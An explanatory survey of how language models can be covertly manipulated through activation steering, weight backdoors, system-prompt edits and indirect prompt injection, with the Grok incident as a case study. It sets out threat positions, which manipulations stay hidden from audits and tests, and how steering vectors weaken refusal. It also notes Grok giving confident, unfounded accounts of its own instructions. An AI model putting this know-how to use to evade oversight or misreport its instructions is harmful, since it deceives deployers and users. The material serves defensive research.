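# Covert manipulation of language models through steering, gradients and prompt injection: threat models and defences

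## How a language model turns text into behaviour

A language model takes in text and computes, for every fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that this fragment comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents that browse the web or send email all work by repeating that computation many times. Covert manipulation means changing what a model does in a way whose cause the user cannot see. Public research has studied three ways to do this, all of which act on the same computation. Someone who can access the model's internal numbers can add to them while the model runs, which researchers call steering. Someone who can compute a gradient, which measures how the output depends on those numbers, can use it to choose the change. Someone who can only place text in front of the model can try prompt injection, which uses text to get the model to follow instructions that the text's author had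 no authority to give.

### From tokens to probabilities

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

Before the model runs, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This prompt becomes about ten tokens. Each token in the model's fixed vocabulary has a row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. Looking up the rows turns the prompt into about ten vectors (lists of numbers). In gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights the AI company OpenAI has published, the vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to a comparison table in *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report of another open model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*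 (2025) gives the length of each token's vector as 2,880, so the embedding matrix alone holds about 579 million numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in gpt-oss-20b. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector that reaches it. It computes an update and adds it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. (Researchers also use "activation" for the other lists of numbers that a layer computes along the way.)

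Each layer makes its additions in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. Attention comes first, and it moves information between tokens. An attention head working at position $i$ computes

$$\text{Attn}(x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself), the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head copies across. A head at the last token, "is", can in this way pull in information that sits at "Dallas". The feedforward block comes second and works on one position at a time:

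$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The function $g$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number separately, and its outputs are the model's neurons. Without $g$, the block would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

Since every step is an addition, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is the original embedding plus everything that any component has written so far:

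$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_{c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

In gpt-oss-20b, 64 attention heads and one feedforward block per layer make a total of 1,560 updates to the residual stream for each token across 24 layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Later layers have no separate record of where a contribution came from, so a vector that an outsider adds to the stream can also change the model's behaviour.

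After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector at "is" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 1 for "banana", their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Raising the logit of "Houston" from 3 to 6 would raise its probability to 73%. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Everything a model does, from answering a question to issuing a command that deletes a file, comes out of this loop as tokens.

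The steps between "Dallas" and "Austin" are harder to see, because the activations are just numbers. Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million components that each respond to something a person can often name, and traced how these components influenced one another. They found that "Dallas" components switched on "Texas" components, which combined with "capital" components to favour "Austin". They also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the "Texas" step in the real model, they suppressed the "Texas" components and switched on "California" ones instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate "Texas" step for this prompt, but weaker evidence about models in general, because the team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

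### Concepts as directions

The "Texas" group is an example of what researchers call a feature. Here, a feature means a direction in activation space that corresponds at least roughly to a recognisable concept. An activation represents the concept to the extent that it points in that direction.

One reason to expect models to store concepts as directions is that most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The input to a neuron is a dot product, calculated by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. If a concept lies along one direction, a neuron in the next layer whose weights point the same way can detect it in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made this argument and popularised the "linear representation hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $x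 = \sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $a_i$ is its direction.

How far this holds depends on the concept, the model and the layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude of places, but each is evidence only for its own concept. The result can also depend on which concept researchers choose to test. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained to identify "black" and "white" pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while those trained to identify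 "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues also point out that two of the theoretical results most often cited for the hypothesis apply only to a model's last layer, while much of the practical work uses the middle layers. Researchers often find a direction for a given concept, but they need to test for it in each model.

### More features than dimensions

A space with 2,880 dimensions has room for at most 2,880 directions at right angles to one another. A model surely needs far more concepts than that to continue arbitrary text. If it gives each concept a direction, some of those directions must overlap.

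The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. For example, if a two-dimensional model has a "Texas" feature along $u = (2, 0)$ and a "contract law" feature along $v = (3, 4)$, the dot product is $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 = 6$, the lengths are 2 and 5, and the cosine similarity is $6/(2 \times 5) = 0.6$.

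If a text about Texas puts 10 units along the first direction, the activation is $(10, 0)$. We measure "contract law" by taking the dot product of this activation with that feature's direction scaled to length one, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The result is 6, even though the text has nothing to do with contracts. This kind of overlap between features, which may have unrelated meanings, is called interference.

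With only two features, a better measurement fixes the problem. The dot product with $(0, 1.25)$ is 0 for any vector along the Texas direction and 1 for $(0.6, 0.8)$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, stress this difference between the direction that represents a feature and the direction that best reads it out. This fix no longer works if a third feature points in a new direction in the same two dimensions, because each readout vector would have to be at right angles to the directions of both other features, and in a plane only the zero vector is at right angles to two different lines.

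Models can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, because few features are active at any one time. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When all the features were active often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so there is always some interference, but features this rare are active together so seldom that the network performs better by storing all five than by dropping some.

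Storing more features than there are dimensions causes much less interference in high-dimensional spaces than in two dimensions. Two random directions in 2,880 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02. If at most $k$ features are active at once, and no two overlap by more than $\epsilon/k$, the total interference on any one reading stays below about $\epsilon$. Garg and colleagues showed that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is then enough to store $m$ features and read each with a dot product, and they proved that far fewer would not be enough. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

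That result shows what is possible, but real models may not spread their features so evenly. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where features share dimensions because there are too few to go around, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because their concepts are related, such as "rock", "paper" and "scissors". In both cases, changing one feature disturbs the others that share its dimensions.

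### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands researchers the list of feature directions. The most widely used tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gong, Lai and Song (2025), in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $a$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from it:

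$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\bar{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or present to some positive degree. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offset vectors to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \bar{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|W_{\text{dec}[\cdot,i]}\|_2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. The column length is included because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching the matching column to compensate.

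Column $i$ of the decoder is what the SAE adds to its reconstruction when feature $i$ is on. The direction of the feature is that column, scaled to length one:

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{W_{\text{dec}[\cdot,i]}}{\|W_{\text{dec}[\cdot,i]}\|_2}$$

Dividing the column $(3, 4)$ by its length, 5, gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Because every direction has length 1, the cosine similarity of two features is the dot product of their directions. To name a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it and usually have another language model describe what the passages share.

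The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features, 32 for each dimension of the activation, on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They found reasons to doubt that the features in such a dictionary are the model's own. In one test, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and some rare, and tested whether four kinds of SAE could find them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. On real activations, SAEs with parts fixed at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on making targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

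I don't think this shows that SAE features are useless. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, doesn't draw that conclusion either.

They conclude that a feature can be used to control a model even when the explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong. A feature's label is a hypothesis, and the overlap between two SAE directions may differ from the overlap between the concepts the model uses.

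### Gradients

A gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes when each input number changes slightly. Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at the point $(2, 1)$. Its gradient there is $(4, 3)$: raise $x_1$ by 0.01 and the result rises by about 0.04, raise $x_2$ by 0.01 and it rises by 0.03. For any small change $\delta$,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$$

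The last term is another dot product, so the output rises fastest for a step of fixed length when the step points along the gradient.

In a language model, $f$ might be the logit of "Austin" and the input the ten embedding vectors of the Dallas prompt. With 2,880 numbers per token, the gradient is a table of 28,800 rates of change. Given the weights, a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Training uses the same calculation, but takes the gradient with respect to the weights instead of the input. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as the model's sensitivity to each part of its input, and the length of each token's row gives a rough score for how much that token matters. Taking the gradient with respect to an activation in a middle layer gives a direction in the same space as the features.

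A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the input. If "Austin" already has a probability of 99.9%, such changes barely move it, and the gradient of that probability is close to zero even at "Dallas", the word that matters most. Methods such as integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The gradient also gives only an estimate of what swapping one word for another would do, because text is made of whole tokens and can't change by tiny amounts as an embedding can.

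### Who is speaking

Unlike the Dallas prompt, which came from a single source, a deployed assistant's input combines text from several sources. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, divided by role labels.

OpenAI (2025) documents the scheme its gpt-oss models use, called the harmony format. Special tokens mark where each message begins, where its header ends and its content starts, and where the message ends. The header names the role. System messages contain settings such as the current date, and developer messages contain the instructions usually called the system prompt. User messages contain what the user typed, tool messages contain what a tool returned, and assistant messages contain the model's own text. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to system messages, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages.

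Suppose a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model writes an assistant message that calls a weather function. Ordinary software runs the function and inserts a tool message reporting 20 degrees and sun. The model then continues from the longer text and writes its answer. The user sees only part of this text. The harmony format sorts assistant text into three channels, one for reasoning, one mostly for tool calls and one for the final response, and OpenAI advises developers not to show users the reasoning.

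The special tokens have embeddings and pass through the layers like any others. The attention formula lets a head draw on a tool message as readily as on a system message, so the model follows the ranking of roles only as far as training has taught it to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models often infer a passage's role from how it sounds rather than from its label.

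## Who could interfere with a model, and what would stay hidden

The roles in a prompt rank the people who write text for a model, but other people can also affect its behaviour. A company that deploys a model has to get the weights, load them into serving software and write a system prompt, and it often connects the model to web pages and email. Each step gives someone a chance to interfere. The people who could interfere differ in what they can read, what they can change and who might catch them.

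### Five positions

Whoever runs the serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, has full access to the model, the requests and the replies. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a dishonest provider or employee could use that access to run a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for, send back a stored reply without running the model, or rewrite a reply before it goes out. They could also train a hidden behaviour into the model and then delete the examples that taught it. In each case the customer gets a normal-looking reply and usually has nothing to compare it with.

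An insider can interfere with a model without having full access to it. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one component of a provider's serving software. Through it, the attacker can read the model's activations, add to them and see how likely the model is to give each answer, but can't read the weights or compute gradients. The attack doesn't change the weights or the prompt, so an audit of either finds nothing wrong.

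A supplier can edit a model's weights before the model reaches the server. The attacker in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) has this access, and might be an outside company, an insider or a compromised intermediary. The edit creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker needs no further access once the customer has installed the model.

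Other suppliers provide only steering files. Each file holds a steering vector, which the serving software multiplies by a number called the steering strength and adds to the model's activations. People share these vectors online, sometimes packaged with code as plug-ins. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious supplier who looks like any other plug-in developer. The supplier needs only public models and ordinary hardware, and doesn't know in advance which model a user will run or what they will ask.

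Someone who can edit the system prompt can change only text, but that text comes before every conversation, and the model is trained to give it priority over what users write.

An outsider has the least access. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes an attacker whose text reaches the model only through tool results, such as a web page or an email that the model retrieves. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker can't change the system prompt, the user's messages or the tool definitions, and can't run code on the server.

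An outsider may still know a great deal about the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to that copy, including its weights and activations. The same person has at most black-box access to the deployed system, which is limited to inputs and outputs. Russinovich points out that having the weights doesn't give an attacker the agent's tools, passwords or servers. An attacker can use a private copy to help plan a change, but still needs a way to deliver it to the deployed system.

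| Position | Can read | Can change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the serving software, or an insider there | Potentially everything: conversations, activations and weights | Activations, prompts, weights and the finished reply | Colleagues who inspect the running server; outsiders only through odd replies |
| Supplier of weights | Its own copy of the model, but not the customer's conversations | The weights, before deployment | A customer who has a trusted copy to compare, or whose tests happen to include the trigger |
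| Supplier of steering files | A public copy of the model, but not the user's conversations | Activations, wherever someone loads the file | A user who tests more than the advertised behaviour; a sharing site that examines what the file does |
| Someone who can edit the system prompt | The current prompt, and sometimes conversations | The instructions that come before every conversation | Anyone who can read the live prompt or its edit history; users only through odd replies |
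| Outsider whose text the model reads | Their own text, and a public copy if the model is open | One piece of the content that the model retrieves | A user who reads that content or the log of the agent's actions; an operator who screens tool results |

A supplier of steering plug-ins may gain much of the operator's access if its file runs code on the server. Many of these plug-ins come in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone opens the file, and Yan and colleagues warn that scanning such files rarely stops this.

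### Three senses of "covert"

A manipulation can be covert in three senses. It is covert in the input if someone who read every token the model received would find nothing odd. It is covert on tests if the model behaves normally on the questions people ordinarily use to check it. It is covert in the response, a property called concealment, if the reply the user sees contains no sign of the manipulation. Few manipulations are covert in all three senses, so calling an attack "stealthy" means little until we know which sense was tested.

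Activation steering doesn't change the input text, so it can't be seen there, but its effects can be obvious on a test. Hashmi and colleagues steered LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open model that fills in blanks over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right, to favour one demographic group. They tested it on 400 questions, each shown with the answers in three different orders. The questions gave too little information to pick anyone, so the correct answer was to abstain. The unsteered model abstained 76% of the time and the steered model 48%. About 8% of the steered model's replies weren't valid answers, up from none. A provider that ran this test on its live service would have a good chance of detecting the steering, but one that ran it on a clean copy of the weights would find nothing.

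A backdoor in a model's weights stays hidden from standard safety checks if the model still answers harmless questions well and refuses harmful ones whenever the trigger is absent. The trigger has to appear in the input text, so a complete log of inputs would contain it, although a reader might not recognise it. The harmful behaviour may also be visible in the response. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* describes an attack in which the triggered model openly complies with a harmful request. This attack deceives the company that deployed the model, while the person who typed the trigger knows what happened.

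In indirect prompt injection, the instruction sits in the web page or email that the agent retrieves, and the agent's log may record the harmful action. But users tend to read only the final response, so they can miss an attack that the response doesn't mention (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

What stays hidden also depends on who is looking. An employee who can open the system prompt, which is part of the model's input, may see at once that something is wrong, while a user who sees only the conversation can't.

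### Steering tools that anyone can get

Steering once required research code, but ordinary serving software now includes it. llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, supports steering vectors under the name "control vectors". Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists options to load one or more control vector files, set their strength and choose the range of layers where they apply. These options are set when the server starts, so they are chosen by the person who runs it, not the people who chat with the model. The developers have also extended control vectors to the supported models that lacked them, according to NewReleases' *ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*.

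Larger services often use vLLM, an open-source program for serving models efficiently. vLLM itself limits access to a model's internal state, according to *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko, Fang and Chen, 2026). The paper describes a plug-in, written at IBM, that lets whoever runs the server read and change activations, for purposes such as detecting adversarial prompts. Another plug-in, vllm-lens, can attach a steering vector to a single request, as the example code in *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* shows. An operator could therefore steer one user's conversation without steering anyone else's.

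Ready-made steering vectors are easy to find on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) lists vectors there for several model families, including Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5. The files are tiny compared with the models, which contain billions of numbers. For example, *gemma 3 control vectors*, a set made for creative writing, contains about 177,000.

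Vector sharing is also limited. Download pages show 308 downloads in a month for the Gemma 3 set and 11 for *Vivy1*, which includes a control vector for the newer Gemma 4. Two pages can't represent all vector sharing, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues also describe it as small compared with model sharing. A malicious file would probably reach few people today unless a popular application adopted it.

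Some companies have also offered steering as an online service. Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding how models work internally, launched Ember as the first hosted service of this kind, with Llama 3.3 70B among its models. Customers could turn individual features up or down without running the model themselves. In *Our approach to safety*, Goodfire described removing features linked to harmful content and filtering inputs and outputs.

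Aidakhmetov and colleagues' listing of Ember as a current paid service is out of date. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* saying it had deprecated the demo and the API through which other software could use the service.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models, still offers hosted steering. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, users can steer with any feature on the site or upload their own vector, through the website or an API that accepts 240 requests an hour. The service returns both the steered reply and the normal one. Users can steer only their own sessions, so the service is useful for studying steering but poorly suited to deceiving a third party.

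Models are most vulnerable to interference through the files and plug-ins that pass from a supplier to a server. Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source steering tools, including llama.cpp's control vectors and vllm-lens. They found no digital signatures to show who published a file and no hash checks to show whether anyone had altered it since. Plug-ins could read and write the residual stream at any layer. The tools also lacked run-time audit logs and monitoring for unusual activations.

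Signatures and hashes would stop someone from swapping a file in transit, but they wouldn't help against a malicious original supplier. Aidakhmetov and colleagues show that a poisoned dataset can usually get past a careful user who recomputes a vector from its source texts, reads those texts and confirms that the vector has its advertised effect.

So the access exists, but none of the sources consulted documents covert activation steering of a deployed product. Hashmi and colleagues ran their attack on public models in a laboratory, and Anthropic openly steered a public chatbot, "Golden Gate Claude". The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it secretly, because a steered service keeps its original weights and prompts, and the tools that Yan and colleagues audited wouldn't leave a log.

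### The change to Grok's system prompt

There is public evidence of an insider changing a deployed chatbot's instructions. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects, such as the streaming service HBO, video games and baseball. Newsday (2025) reported that Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true and got a reply about the same claims.

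Golbeck suspected deliberate tampering because Grok's replies contained nearly identical points whatever the question. A chatbot picks its tokens partly at random, so its answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response.

CNBC reproduced the replies and asked whether anyone had programmed Grok to promote the claim, and Grok's answer was no, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. VentureBeat reported that Grok's later answer to another user was that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompt. Neither answer is good evidence, because a model can produce a confident account of its instructions whether or not it is true.

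The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday 15 May it posted a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full. xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's review process.

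xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible, and it gave no technical details of the change or of how it had got past review.

This manipulation was clumsy in the three senses above. Anyone at xAI with access to the prompt could read the instruction. Almost any question worked as a test, and the effect was obvious in the responses. Users could infer that someone had interfered, but they had to wait for xAI to confirm how.

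Golbeck thought that whoever made the change also made a mistake that caused the reply to appear far more often than intended. If she was right, people noticed the manipulation because of that mistake. If the slant had appeared only in answers to questions about South Africa, it would have been much easier to mistake for something Grok had learned in training.

Engadget reported an earlier case in February 2025, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone. Missing sources are harder to notice than an irrelevant paragraph about South Africa, because a user has to know what the reply should have contained.

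Publishing prompts helps outsiders only if the published text matches the text on the server. xAI maintains a public collection of Grok's prompts. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic content and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). When xAI explained the episode, it quoted prompt text that it held partly to blame, but the software developer Simon Willison found that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. Even an accurate collection would not reveal a steering vector, because steering does not change the prompt.

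## Steering a model by changing its internal features

Unlike the change to Grok's system prompt, steering acts on the model's activations. The operator picks a layer and adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token position:

$$H' = H + \alpha v$$

Here $H$ is the table of activations at that layer, with one row per token, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The later layers receive $H'$ instead of $H$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept. The addition happens again for each new token, so it can affect the whole reply. Some researchers first scale $v$ to length one and others keep its original length, so the same $\alpha$ may be a much larger push in one study than in another.

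### Where the vector comes from

The most common source is a contrast between two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The vector is the difference between their average activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}$$

Suppose two cheerful texts give the activations $(4, 1)$ and $(6, 3)$, and two gloomy texts give $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 2)$. The averages are $(5, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, so the steering vector is $(3, 0)$. The second number varies between texts but is unrelated to cheerfulness, and it cancels out.

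Real datasets often use pairs of texts that share a question and differ only in the answer. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with the answer "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats. The vectors worked about equally well on average, but the cosine similarity between vectors trained on the same examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Someone checking a steering file therefore can't expect to recognise its purpose by comparing it with a reference vector for the same behaviour.

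The other common source of $v$ is a sparse autoencoder. The operator searches its dictionary for a feature with a suitable label and uses that feature's decoder column as $v$, without having to write contrasting texts. A variant called clamping holds the feature at a chosen value, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already is.

### Weak, moderate and excessive strength

Weak steering barely changes the output. Moderate steering makes the concept appear in a reply that still answers the question, and excessive steering produces repetition or nonsense.

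*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how token probabilities change with steering strength in a simplified model, then tests the result on eleven language models. As strength increases, most tokens related to the concept become more likely, reach a peak and then become less likely. A few keep becoming more likely until they displace the rest. With strong steering towards "joy", the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

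Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the steering strength $\alpha$ is small, the increase in loss is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. This happens because training has already brought the model close to its best predictions, where a tiny change in any direction barely affects the loss. Weak steering therefore does little harm to the model's predictions, which helps developers but also makes covert steering harder to notice.

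When the steering strength $\alpha$ is very large, the reply stops depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it. For example, if the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the steering vector is $(1, 0)$, then $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$, which still carries plenty of information about the prompt. But $\alpha = 1000$ gives $(1003, 4)$, which becomes about $(1, 0.004)$ when rescaled to length one, so the later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the user asked.

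In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and used GPT-4.1 to score the replies. The target trait usually peaked at low to moderate steering strength, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased.

### How a push spreads to other features

Section one showed that overlapping features can interfere when someone reads one of them. The overlap also matters when someone changes one. Suppose a toy model represents formal tone along $a = (1, 0)$ and refusal along $b = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length one, and their cosine similarity is −0.6. A request produces the activation $h = (1, 3)$, so the refusal reading is $b \cdot h = -0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 1.8$. The model refuses whenever this reading is above 1, so it refuses this request.

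An operator who wants more formal replies adds 2 units along $a$. The activation becomes $(3, 3)$, the refusal reading falls to 0.6, and the model answers. In general, for directions of length one,

$$(h + \alpha a) \cdot b = h \cdot b + \alpha \cos(a, b)$$

so the push changed the reading by $2 \times (-0.6) = -1.2$. A request that produced $(1, 6)$ would start with a reading of 4.2 and fall to 3.0, and the model would still refuse it. The push matters most for requests near the threshold. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, can bring a harmful request closer to that threshold, and steering can then take it across.

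Side effects like this are common in real models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of three open models towards about 50 behaviours and used another model to score the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

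The toy calculation predicts these effects poorly. In the toy model, a push of 2 units along refusal would lower the formality reading by the same 1.2, but real side effects often depend on which of the two features is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The best version of it that Ong and colleagues tried explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

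They did better by estimating how later layers transform the push. Using ordinary, unsteered replies, they trained a probe $r_j$ to read each behaviour $j$ from a later layer. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts activations at that layer from activations at the steered one. Their forecast for the effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Among the 10% of effects forecast to be largest, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. These forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace testing the steered model.

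### Ordinary vectors that weaken refusal

The most studied side effect of steering is weaker refusal of harmful requests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even steering in random directions can cause this. They tested models on 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, all of which the models refused without steering. Another model judged the steered replies, counting incoherent ones as safe. Random steering raised compliance from 0% to 1–13%, depending on the model and the request. The first version of the paper gave 2–27%.

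Averaged over 1,000 random directions and all 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. SAE features also averaged 4.6% on the Llama model. In a separate test on a single request, their rate was 1–4 percentage points higher than that of random directions, but the full benchmark provides little evidence that a feature's meaning made it more dangerous.

Of 1,000 SAE features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request. The average feature succeeded on only 4.6 requests out of 100, but at that rate a feature will usually succeed on at least one. The most effective feature worked on 35 requests, and its label concerned modal verbs, such as "might" and "could". A feature that worked on one category of request often failed on others, so a developer can't show that a feature is safe by testing a few prompts. General ability tests wouldn't help much either,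 because at the steering strength used for the full benchmark, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 1%.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors that a developer might want to use, rather than random directions. One made models more willing to answer harmless requests, and another made them produce JSON, a structured data format. The team built both vectors from harmless instructions, then asked the steered models 400 harmful questions without jailbreaks.

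The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was small because the model refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering and 0% after. The JSON vector had a clearer benefit for Llama-2-7B, raising the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

Xiong and colleagues trace much of this to the first few tokens of a reply. Steering changed the model's predictions most at those positions, where a model usually starts to either refuse or answer. Once it starts answering, it tends to continue. In a preliminary test, the team reduced the damage by including harmful requests in the data used to build the compliance vector.

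Developers also steer models to stop them refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé compared five ways of doing this on four models, adjusting each method so that the models would still refuse requests that really are harmful. The steered models kept most of their safety on direct harmful requests. When the researchers added jailbreak text, safety scores fell by 0.05 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

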